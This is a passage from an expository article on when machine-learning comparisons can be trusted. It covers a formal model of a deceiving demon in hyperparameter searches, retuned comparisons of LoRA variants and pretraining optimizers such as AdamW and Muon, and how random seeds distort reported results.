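To work out when a reader can trust such comparisons, Cooper and colleagues examine the whole process that leads from a search to a belief. A search has its own settings, called hyper-hyperparameters, such as the spacing of a grid or the range from which a random search draws. Each search produces a log, which records its settings, seeds and measurements in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search. A reader then draws a conclusion, such as "SGD beats Adam", from one or more logs.

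They then imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that wants to mislead the reader. The demon can run any allowed search with any settings and seed, and it can delete logs it doesn't like. It can't fake a result or predict the random number generator, and it has a limited computing budget, *t*. Real researchers rarely try to mislead, but they choose from the same searches, often by habit or accident, so whatever protects a reader from the demon also protects them from researchers' choices.

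Two operators express this in symbols. Let *p* be a claim, and let ¬ mean "not".

- *◇ₜp* means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make *p* true and takes time *t* or less on average. The demon can be certain of success because it can repeat a search until it gets lucky.
- *Bp* means that the reader concludes *p*. She never concludes both *p* and ¬*p*, but she may conclude neither.

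A way of drawing conclusions is safe, or "*t*-non-deceptive", if

*¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)*

where ∧ means "and". In words, the demon must not have one strategy within its budget that makes the reader believe *p* and another that makes her believe ¬*p*. A reader who simply trusts the best score from each search fails this test in the Adam dispute if the demon can afford either grid.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a safe reader always exists. Call the trusting reader naive and write her beliefs as *Bₙ*. A sceptical reader, *B\**, believes *p* only if the naive reader does and the demon could not have made the naive reader believe the opposite:

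*B\*p ≡ Bₙp ∧ ¬◇ₜBₙ¬p*

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the demon can make the sceptic believe *p* and can also, with another strategy, make her believe ¬*p*.
2. If she can come to believe *p*, the demon can reach a point at which it is unable to make the naive reader believe ¬*p* within its budget.
3. A demon that began with no logs can always delete everything and start again. Whatever it is unable to do at that later point, it was therefore unable to do at the start, so *¬◇ₜBₙ¬p* is true.
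4. If she can come to believe ¬*p*, the demon can make the naive reader believe ¬*p*, because the sceptic never believes anything that the naive reader doesn't. So *◇ₜBₙ¬p* is true.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition was false.

The sceptic's caution protects her from being misled, but it often leaves her with no conclusion. In the Adam dispute, a demon with enough compute to search either grid could lead the naive reader to either conclusion, so the sceptic accepts neither. She also has to know what every search within the demon's compute budget could have shown, which may be impractical to work out.

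The sceptic's beliefs are guaranteed to be consistent, but they may still be wrong. Suppose the rules allow only searches that keep *ε* at 10⁻⁸ and follow the 2017 learning-rate schedule. Honest searches would keep favouring SGD, the demon would struggle to produce a log that favoured Adam, and the defence would let the sceptic conclude that SGD is better. That conclusion would mislead anyone free to tune *ε*. Cooper and colleagues state that their defence does not guarantee that the favoured algorithm is really better.

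### Defended random search

Cooper and colleagues build a usable version of the sceptic with random search, which draws configurations from a probability distribution. The researcher runs *K × R* trials instead of *K* and splits them into *R* groups of *K*. A naive reader judges each group separately, and the sceptic accepts a claim only if all *R* verdicts agree. She ignores any log that does not have *K × R* trials.

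The demon can still choose the distribution, so the theorem needs a limit on how much the allowed distributions differ. The limit is a number *γ*. For any set of configurations, no allowed distribution may give it more than *e^γ* times the probability that another allowed distribution gives it. With *γ* = 0.1, for example, no configuration can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one distribution as under another. Theorem 1 states that the sceptic is safe if

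*R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)*

The exponent contains *K* because small differences in likelihood multiply across draws. If one draw can be *e^γ* times as likely under another distribution, a particular set of *K* draws can be *e^(γK)* times as likely. The more similar the distributions are, the harder it is for one to yield *p* almost every time while another yields ¬*p* almost every time. At least one of the two conclusions then has a limited chance of appearing in each group, and its chance of appearing in all *R* groups shrinks quickly as *R* grows.

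Suppose each group has 10 trials and the demon can afford 1,000 trials on average. The theorem then requires the following:

| *γ* | Largest allowed ratio, *e^γ* | Groups needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 17 | 170 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 45 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 122 | 1,220 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1,485 | 14,850 |

At *γ* = 0.1 this is efficient, because an honest researcher who runs 170 trials is protected from a demon with 1,000. The verdict that is harder to get has at most a 73% chance in any one group, so it has at most a 0.5% chance in all 17. The demon would need about 35,000 trials on average to get it in every group. The formula is cautious, and by the same reasoning 9 groups would be enough. Quadrupling the demon's budget only doubles the number of groups needed.

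At *γ* = 1, the theorem adds nothing, because a log with 101 groups contains 1,010 trials, which exceeds the demon's budget, so the sceptic is safe without it. For these values of *K* and *t*, the formula gives a number of trials below the demon's budget only if *γ* is below about 0.46, a ratio of about 1.6. Larger groups make the condition stricter. With 50 trials per group, even *γ* = 0.1 requires 55 groups, or 2,750 trials.

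Real disagreements about search spaces are much larger than this. If one range includes values of *ε* that another leaves out, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to those values is infinite, and no number of groups satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore applies only when people agree on which values are possible and differ slightly about how often to try them. It doesn't cover a choice between *ε* = 10⁻⁸ and a range of 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, which is the kind of choice that caused the Adam dispute.

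### The defence in practice

Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version on the same image task. They first tried powers of ten for *ε* from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², then narrowed the range to 10¹⁰ to 10¹², where the results were best. Next, they ran 200 random trials for each optimizer. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 11 logs at random, obtained a naive verdict from each and recorded the majority verdict. The sceptic reached a conclusion only if a large enough share of the rounds agreed.

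| Claim | Rounds against the claim | 75% agreement required | 80% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD beats Adam | 78.8% | Reject | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Heavy ball beats Adam | 83.2% | Reject | Reject | No conclusion |

Rejecting a claim here means concluding that the older optimizer is not better, so the two may still be tied. The verdict depends on a threshold the researcher chooses, so the defence adds another degree of freedom. A careful user would fix the threshold before looking at the results. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this version, which replaced unanimity with majorities and reused the same 200 trials per optimizer across all 10,000 rounds. Because of that reuse, the rounds don't count as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence.

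The heavy-ball result also depends partly on the search ranges. Cooper and colleagues drew heavy ball's learning rate from almost the whole interval between 0 and 1, and its momentum from about 0.5 to 1. For Adam, they drew the ratio of learning rate to *ε* only from 0.5 to 0.7. This ratio plays the same role as heavy ball's learning rate when *ε* is huge. Every Adam run scored between 91% and 92.2%. About a third of the heavy-ball runs scored 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, and these failures occurred mostly with high learning rates, high momentum or both.

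Yet the best heavy-ball run reached 92.44%, against 92.14% for the best Adam run. A comparison of the best runs would put heavy ball slightly ahead, though luck could easily account for a 0.3-point lead after 200 trials each. Cooper and colleagues attribute the failures to bad random seeds and count it as a strength that their method doesn't rely on a single run. But heavy ball also did worse in the vote because its range was wide and included poor settings, while Adam's was narrow and already close to good ones. The 83.2% therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the ranges.

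### Whether a search space can have a probability

Cooper and colleagues chose logic over statistics because they think nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to the choice of search space. They argue that researchers don't draw their grids from a distribution, and that it is unclear which distribution would represent those grids. Logic avoids this problem because it deals only with what is possible. But an absurd search then counts as much as a sensible one, unless somebody first decides which searches to allow.

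Choi and colleagues assigned probabilities to configurations by declaring a range for each hyperparameter and sampling uniformly from it, usually on a logarithmic scale. For several tasks, they ran 500 trials per optimizer, then repeatedly resampled those trials to simulate a researcher who could run only 100. This gave an average best score, with an interval around it, that estimates how well somebody would do with 100 random trials from those ranges.

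The answer holds only for that range, and choosing the range took judgement. Choi and colleagues ran initial experiments to pick their final ranges, sometimes more than once, and concede that they can't easily quantify the effort this took. They published both the initial and final ranges, so readers can at least see what changed.

A declared range can therefore serve as a probability distribution when it describes a specific user, such as an engineer who will search exactly that range. The range doesn't show how likely another researcher is to choose a different one. Past practice might offer a rough guide. Choi and colleagues found that most papers on optimizers left *ε* at its default or didn't report it, while some applied projects had used values up to 1. Weighting search spaces by how often people use them would estimate what a typical researcher finds. In 2017, this weighting would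 have favoured the default *ε* simply because few people had tried anything else.

Both groups recommend that researchers publish their search spaces. Cooper and colleagues also advise widening each range until performance starts to fall, as the 2017 study did for learning rates but not for *ε*. That rule can fail if the researcher widens one range at a time. Raising *ε* at a fixed learning rate makes Adam's steps smaller and training very slow, so the researcher would see performance fall and stop widening the range too early. Choi and colleagues avoided this by searching over *ε* and the ratio *α/ε*, so the learning rate *α* rose with *ε*.

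## Experiments that tune every method separately

Researchers can test whether a published advantage comes from the method or from its settings by repeating the comparison with both methods tuned. They fix the models, the data and the length of training, give each method its own hyperparameter search under the same rules, and compare the best results. If the baseline now performs about as well, the original gap came mostly from tuning.

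In 2018, Melis and colleagues retuned LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, and found that the standard design did best once every design had a fair hyperparameter search. The same year, Lucic and colleagues re-evaluated generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. More recent studies apply the same approach to fine-tuning language models and to the optimizers used to train them from scratch.

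### LoRA and nine variants

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. A language model stores its weights in large matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method. It leaves a matrix *W* of *m* rows and *n* columns unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it, *B* with *m* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *n* columns. For an input *x*, the output becomes

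*h = Wx + γBAx*

where *γ* is a scaling factor and *r* is called the rank. If *W* is 1,024 by 1,024, LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before.

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA, often with large reported gains. The reported improvement was around 10% for PiSSA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense reasoning. A later variant, LoFT, had a reported gain of a further 40.0% over DoRA. Most earlier studies had not tuned the learning rate of plain LoRA, so *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared it with nine variants after a separate hyperparameter search for each method.

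Five variants change only the starting values of *A* and *B*. PiSSA takes them from the largest components of *W*, MiLoRA from the smallest, OLoRA from a different factorisation of *W*, and LoRA-GA from the gradient on the new task. Init[AB] fills both matrices at random. Three variants change the form of the update. DoRA trains the size of each column separately from its direction, GraLoRA gives each block of the matrix its own small adapter, and RandLoRA combines fixed random matrices and trains only their scaling. LoFT changes the optimizer so that its steps resemble those of full fine-tuning.

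The study used four open models, Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. The tasks were mathematics, commonsense reasoning, code and instruction following. Lee and colleagues tried four learning rates per factor of ten, in most cases over a roughly thousandfold range, and set the ranges so that the best value fell inside. For some combinations of model and task, they also varied the batch size (16 to 512) and the rank (4 to 256). They trained each Qwen and Gemma configuration three times, but each Llama configuration only once.

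Only two comparisons, Qwen on mathematics and Gemma on commonsense reasoning, included all nine variants. Most other comparisons included only PiSSA, MiLoRA, Init[AB] and DoRA.

On Qwen3-0.6B, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64, the best scores of all ten methods lay within 0.84 percentage points of one another. GraLoRA came first and OLoRA last. The best learning rate for PiSSA was a tenth of the best one for LoRA, so the result of a comparison at one shared rate depends heavily on the rate:

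| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy (%) | PiSSA accuracy (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 24.52 | 44.51 | PiSSA by 19.99 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 48.37 | 49.43 | PiSSA by 1.06 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 49.60 | 43.84 | LoRA by 5.76 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 40.76 | 27.18 | LoRA by 13.58 |
| Best rate for each | 49.60 | 49.43 | LoRA by 0.17 |

Researchers who ran both methods at the lowest of these rates could report a 20-point improvement, while those who used 2 × 10⁻⁴ could report a clear failure. A shared rate can also give a fair comparison by luck. At 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, LoRA, PiSSA, DoRA, MiLoRA and Init[AB] all scored within 0.4 points of one another.

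The gaps between best scores were similarly small elsewhere: 0.52 points for Gemma on mathematics, 0.43 and 1.75 for Llama-2-7B on mathematics and code, and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on mathematics. However, LoRA came last of five methods in the Llama-2-7B code comparison, 1.75 points behind Init[AB]. That comparison used a batch size of 128. Allowing every method to also use a batch size of 16 reduces LoRA's deficit to 0.88 points. These are single runs, so some of either gap could be due to chance.

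The order of the methods also changed with the rank. On Gemma, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points on mathematics at ranks of 32 and below, but led it by 0.22 points at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. DoRA did best at low ranks, leading LoRA by 1.1 points at rank 8. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only that no variant has a consistent advantage, not that they are identical.

### How far to trust the tie

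Lee and colleagues appear to have used test scores to pick the best learning rates. Their best scores are the highest points on curves of test accuracy, and they describe no validation set. Each best score is therefore probably a little too high. Near the top of the curves for Qwen, repeated runs typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the average of three runs has a standard error of about 0.17. Picking the best of three or four nearly equal learning rates would then add 0.15 to 0.2 points to the best score.

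An error of that size, which affects every method, can't explain how a 20-point gap disappears. But it makes the ranking of ten methods that fall within 0.84 points of each other unreliable. Three runs per method are also too few to rule out a real difference of half a point.

The choice of which settings to leave fixed also matters. Lee and colleagues mostly followed PiSSA for the learning-rate schedule, the warm-up period at the start of training and the layers to adapt. DoRA, MiLoRA and Init[AB] originally used a different schedule, and DoRA and MiLoRA also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Those methods might do better with their original settings. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the fixed settings could change the results, and that some variants they didn't test have beaten LoRA after a thorough learning-rate search. One of these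 is LoRA-One, with a reported gain of about 2% on Llama.

### Why the best learning rates differ

Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by curvature, or how sharply the loss (the error that training reduces) bends as the weights change. Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½*λw*², where *w* is the distance from the minimum and *λ* is the curvature. The gradient is *λw*, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate *α* changes *w* to

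*w − αλw = (1 − αλ)w*

With *α* = 1/*λ*, a single step reaches the minimum. If *α* is above 2/*λ*, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than the one before, so training diverges. The direction with the greatest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all the others.

The starting values affect this limit. Changing *B* alters the product *BA* in proportion to the size of *A*, and the reverse is also true, so the loss reacts more sharply when the two matrices start out large. Lee and colleagues estimated the greatest curvature at the start of training for plain LoRA and for the five variants that change the starting values. On Qwen3-0.6B they found:

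| Variant | Curvature compared with LoRA | Best learning rate compared with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | About 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | About 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | About 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | Up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |

Higher curvature went with a lower best learning rate, as the theory predicts, but the rate didn't fall in proportion for OLoRA and LoRA-GA. On Gemma and Llama-2-7B, PiSSA also had much higher curvature than LoRA, but its best rate was lower by only about half. The formula describes plain gradient descent, whereas these experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam with a modified weight decay, and the curvature changes during training. The measurement also doesn't explain differences between LoRA and the variants that share its starting point, such as DoRA. It is still a quick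 way to decide where to begin a search, taking about ten minutes per layer on one graphics processor.

### A larger comparison with one seed

In January 2026, a separate team, He, Ye and colleagues, reached much the same result in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They tested 20 variants with their own software. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with rank 8 and one seed.

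At the lowest learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.82%, a gap of more than 11 points. When each method used its best rate, the only variant to beat LoRA on GSM8K was LoRA+, which gives the two thin matrices different learning rates. It scored 75.59% against LoRA's 75.51%, a difference of one question out of 1,319. On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, the variants RandLoRA and RaSA were marginally ahead of LoRA.

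LoRA+ won on GSM8K by one question with one seed, which is no evidence that it would win again. The study's other measurements probably matter more to a user choosing between methods that tie on accuracy. On identical hardware, DoRA needed 75% more memory than LoRA, and a variant called LoRAMoE took over 36 hours to train, compared with less than five for LoRA.

He and colleagues also varied the batch size while holding the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA's accuracy fell from 72.71% to 65.28% when the batch grew to 256 examples, while LoRA-GA's held up. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rate rises with the batch size, so at least part of LoRA's drop, and of LoRA-GA's apparent advantage, may come from a learning rate that was too low for the larger batch.

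### Optimizers for pretraining

Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a huge amount of text, is much more expensive than fine-tuning, so even a small speedup is valuable. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining, and inventors of newer optimizers often claim that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested these claims by tuning AdamW and ten rivals. They first released the study in 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

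Several papers took the settings for their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe and used them for models of about 100 million weights. Wen and colleagues made this baseline up to twice as fast by changing only the peak learning rate. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed just because the baseline had the wrong learning rate.

The comparison covered models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. Most experiments trained them on one, two, four or eight times the Chinchilla ratio, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. An influential 2022 study recommended that ratio as the best use of a fixed computing budget.

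To measure speed, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size:

*L(D) = aD^(−b) + c*

*D* is the number of training tokens, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. To calculate another optimizer's speedup over AdamW, they solved the equation for the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

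The largest speedup was on the smallest models, where the best optimizer was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best optimizers were all matrix-based. They multiply the gradient of each weight matrix by other matrices, whereas AdamW scales each weight's gradient separately. Two of them, Muon and Soap, were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. At that size Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on ordinary benchmarks. After training on eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15% over ten tasks and Muon 66.98%.

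The speedups are measured in tokens rather than time. According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation can keep the extra computation of matrix-based optimizers below 10% per step. If the overhead were close to 10%, a 1.1-fold speedup in tokens would save almost no computation.

Copying AdamW's settings to another optimizer can also put that optimizer at a disadvantage. Lion, an optimizer that needs less memory, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Kron, a matrix-based optimizer, beat AdamW only with a weight decay of about 0.5.

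Tuning the baseline doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over either. The team that introduced the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's peak learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best rate much lower than it would be with proper shuffling. After shuffling the text properly and retuning, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models under half a billion weights.

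### Rankings that cross during training

Researchers sometimes compare optimizers before training has finished, to save money or because one curve already looks better. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays towards the end of a run. Some settings, such as a different weight decay, also make the loss fall quickly at first and then level off. They recommend comparing models only after each has trained for the full planned length.

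In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of seven optimizers on one text task depended on when they were compared. Diffusion models learn to turn noise or corrupted text into clean images or text. An optimizer called Schedule-Free had the best score at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500. The other six then lowered their learning rates over the last 6,000 steps, which Schedule-Free is designed not to do, and all of them overtook it.

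### Coordinate descent and its limits

AdamW has at least eight settings worth tuning, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and length of warm-up. With five values for each, a full grid would contain 390,625 configurations. Wen and colleagues used coordinate descent instead, which changes one setting at a time:

1. Start from a configuration close to the one in the optimizer's original paper.
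2. Hold every setting but one fixed, and try every listed value of that one.
3. Keep the best value if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Do the same for each remaining setting, and repeat the whole process until no single change helps enough.

With five values per setting, one pass needs about 40 runs. In one example, AdamW started with a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch size from 256 to 128 lowered it to 3.263.

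Coordinate descent stops when no single change helps, even if changing two settings together would. Suppose the loss is 3.30 at the current learning rate and batch size, 3.32 after raising only the learning rate, 3.31 after raising only the batch size, and 3.26 after raising both. The search will stay at 3.30. Adam's *ε* and learning rate pose the same problem because they have to rise together. The result can therefore depend on the starting point, which here came from the inventors of each optimizer.

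Even this search took too much compute to run for every combination of model size and amount of text, so Wen and colleagues ran it in full for only six. For the next six, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between the first six. A setting counted as stable if the same value appeared in a configuration within 0.0064 of the best loss in all of the first six.

For most optimizers, Wen and colleagues chose the settings of the 1.2-billion-weight models without a search, by extrapolating from a formula fitted to the smaller models' best settings. A full search for AdamW at one times the Chinchilla amount improved on the formula by no more than 0.003, which is reassuring, but they didn't run this check for Muon or Soap. The drop from 1.4 to about 1.3 between the smallest and the middle-sized models was measured with directly tuned settings, while the further drop to 1.1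 depends partly on extrapolated ones. Wen and colleagues also predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and one times the Chinchilla amount. They have not tested this, and 7 billion is almost six times the size of their largest model.

### Two benchmarks with different winners

In 2025, Semenov and colleagues published another large benchmark of optimizers for language models. They ranked AdEMAMix and Mars, two methods related to AdamW that reduce random variation in its steps, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues instead ranked Muon ahead of Mars, and didn't test AdEMAMix.

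Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Each gradient is an average over a batch, so small batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimizers built to reduce noise. For models of about 130 million weights, Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The batch sizes probably differed because of hardware. Semenov's team seems to have used one to eight graphics processors, for which small batches may work better. Wen's team had 128 of Google's specialised chips, which need large batches to run efficiently.

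Batch size can't explain everything, because Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens for their 720-million-weight models. Wen and colleagues point to tuning as the explanation in that case. Semenov's team carried learning rates over from smaller models without retuning them for some optimizers, and ended up with 0.001 to 0.002. Wen's own searches at 520 million weights usually favoured 0.004 to 0.008. Wen's team also improved Muon's results by giving it a separate learning rate for the layers that represent individual tokens. This is Wen and colleagues' side of a disagreement, and they describe it as an initial investigation.

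*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, October 2026) tested the general idea directly. It shares an author with the study by Wen and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent. It compared Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP (the same optimizer as Soap above) and Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimizer. Every run used about 1.7 billion tokens, and each optimizer was retuned by coordinate descent at each batch size.

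SOAP was best for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 nats (the unit of the loss). At 2 million tokens it dropped to third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. The winner changed in the same way when the researchers replaced weight decay with a different method of controlling the size of the weights. Muon led Shampoo by only 0.0035 nats at 512,000 tokens and trailed it by only 0.0037 at 2 million. Wen and colleagues ignored improvements of 0.003 or less in their own searches, so gaps this small are close to the limit of what such tuning can detect.

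Dang and colleagues also proved that a reversal can occur even with perfect tuning. Their proof uses an artificial problem with two directions, one flat and noisy, the other steep and noiseless. Plain SGD moves slowly along the flat direction because the gradient is small there. Newton's method divides each gradient by the curvature, so it moves equally fast in both directions, but this also magnifies the noise in the flat one.

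With a fixed amount of data, small batches allow many noisy steps. This favors SGD, which then has enough steps to make progress and is less affected by the noise than Newton's method. Large batches allow only a few, cleaner steps, which suits Newton's method. For any sufficiently large amount of data, there is a problem of this kind on which SGD does better with one example per batch and Newton's method does better with all the data in one batch, even when both use the best possible learning rate and momentum.

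These results make Wen and colleagues' explanation more plausible but don't confirm it. Dang and colleagues tested neither Mars nor AdEMAMix, and their smallest batch was larger than those in Semenov's most thorough experiments. A direct test would retune Muon, Mars and AdEMAMix at batch sizes of 20,000 and 400,000 tokens, using the same code.

The task can change the winner as well. Bolatov and colleagues gave seven optimizers the same number of trials on each of four diffusion tasks, then retrained the winning configurations with three seeds. AdamW tied for the lead on one text task and on images of faces. On news sentences, Muon reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 61.6, against 68.2 for AdamW. SOAP was slightly worse than AdamW on those sentences but narrowly beat it on descriptions of molecules. Muon therefore led on the news sentences even though AdamW had the same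 number of trials, but the trial runs were only 20% of the full length, and the best settings for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

### Inferences from best scores

Retuning gives stronger evidence about what a method can do than about what it can't. No experiment can show that PiSSA will never beat LoRA, for example, because that would require trying every setting PiSSA could use. If two methods tie after a search, we can safely conclude only that the search found no advantage. If one still leads, a better search for the other might close the gap.

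Researchers also have to decide what counts as an equal search. Bolatov and colleagues gave every optimizer the same number of trials on a given task, which suits a reader with a fixed tuning budget. Wen and colleagues kept tuning until no change to a single setting improved the result, which comes closer to each optimizer's best performance but gives more runs to optimizers with more settings. An optimizer that is hard to tune could look better under the second rule than under the first.

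Neither rule helps someone who can't tune at all, and the LoRA results show that best scores are of little use to them. On Qwen3-0.6B, LoRA and PiSSA scored almost the same at their best learning rates. Averaged over all 13 rates that Lee and colleagues tried at rank 128, PiSSA scored higher, at 41.2% to LoRA's 38.8%. Without the three lowest rates, at which LoRA barely learns, LoRA scored higher, at 42.7% to 40.5%.

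## Repeated runs that change only the random seed

When two tuned methods score half a point apart, random variation in training may explain the whole gap. Researchers usually check this by repeating each run with new seeds and keeping every other setting fixed. These repeats show how much the score varies with the seed at one configuration, but many researchers treat them as evidence about the method in general.

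### What a seed controls

A seed fixes a program's sequence of random numbers, but programs use that sequence for different things, so a reader who sees "three seeds" in a paper needs to know what they changed. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that learn to locate items on a screen, the seed picked 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, shuffled them and controlled the random sampling of the model's answers. Every run began from identical weights, so the spread between three seeds, 0.4 to 0.9 points, excludes chance variation from the earlier training. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) varied the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) ran its models at temperature 0, where a language model takes the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random, so the three seeds were only labels for three runs.

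Fixing the seed lets other people repeat a run, which helps them find bugs, but it doesn't always work. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, points out that the software library TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. Even a successful repeat reproduces any advantage that came from chance, so if seed 42 happens to suit method A, method A will come out ahead every time someone reruns the comparison with that seed.

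In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the competition team nearly drew a false conclusion from a single seed. With seed 42, errors on 1,000 test items fell from 49 to 35 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples, so more data looked helpful. When the team retrained with three new seeds, the average stayed at about 40 errors at every training-set size.

### Fixed, shared and selected seeds

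If a researcher fixes the seed before seeing any results, the score is fair because the results can't influence the choice of seed. But a single run doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds.

Researchers can also give both methods the same seeds and compare them seed by seed. This pairing helps if a seed that is lucky for one method is also lucky for the other. If the scores have standard deviations *σ_A* and *σ_B* and the correlation between paired scores is *ρ*, the variance of the difference is

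*σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B*

so a high correlation cancels most of the noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning methods, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. The new method, VEPO, beat the standard one, GRPO, by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the average gain is 0.44 points. The paired differences give 0.10.

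Sharing seeds doesn't guarantee this benefit. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) also compared GRPO with a variant on three shared seeds, using competition mathematics problems. The variant's lead in the share of problems solved at the first attempt was −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points. The paired standard error is 0.45, slightly larger than the unpaired 0.35. Once two models start to differ, they soon produce different answers in training, so the same random numbers may no longer affect them in the same way. When each model had 256 attempts per problem, the variant led on all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The main experiment used the seed with the largest lead on both measures. That may be chance, since the seed was 42, a conventional choice, but anyone who saw only that run would have overestimated the method.

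A researcher can also run several seeds and pick the one that scores best. Bethard considers this safe if the seed is treated like any other hyperparameter and chosen on validation data, and it makes sense for someone who needs one good model. Picking the seed by test score inflates the result, as any selection on test data does. *MLToolBench* (2026) avoided this by testing the final model from every run. All three runs of its training method beat all three runs of the rival method, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the methods were equal.

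Bethard also classified 85 language-processing papers published between 2015 and 2021. He found that 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed. He calls both practices risky, the second because a method's performance also depends on its other hyperparameters.

### Ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) ran the largest scan of seeds, a deliberately simple experiment that trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so most seeds made little difference. But the worst run scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, and Picard notes that a gap of this size could help get a paper into a selective conference.

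Chance alone could explain the top score. The expected maximum of 10,000 draws from a bell curve with the same average and spread is about 90.9%. The experiment provides no evidence that the winning seed would help a different network.

Picard also trained 500 models for twice as long. Their accuracy stopped improving, but the spread between seeds didn't shrink. On ImageNet, he fine-tuned three pretrained models with 50 seeds each and found gaps of about 0.4 to 0.5 points between the best and worst runs. These gaps probably understate the variation, because all the runs of each model shared the same pretrained weights. He suspects that researchers search over seeds without meaning to. Someone who keeps making small, useless changes to a model gets a new random result each time, and may keep the change that happened to give the best result.

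According to *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a more recent independent study ran unchanged training code 693 times on a benchmark for training speed. It estimated that about one in seven useless changes would pass a check with one seed.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds, on five tasks that included image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting how protein fragments bind. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. The researchers also repeated whole hyperparameter searches 20 times for each of three search methods, and differences in the chosen settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights. A researcher who changes only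 the initial weights therefore misses most of the variation. The total variation was about as large as the typical gain that new papers reported on these tasks.

### Settings that suit only the tuning seeds

Hyperparameters can overfit to seeds as they can to validation examples. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, demonstrated this with Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to swing itself upwards. They tuned a standard learning algorithm on one or more seeds, then tested the chosen settings on ten new ones. DEHB is a search method that tries many configurations in short runs and continues the promising ones. Lower scores are better:

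| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
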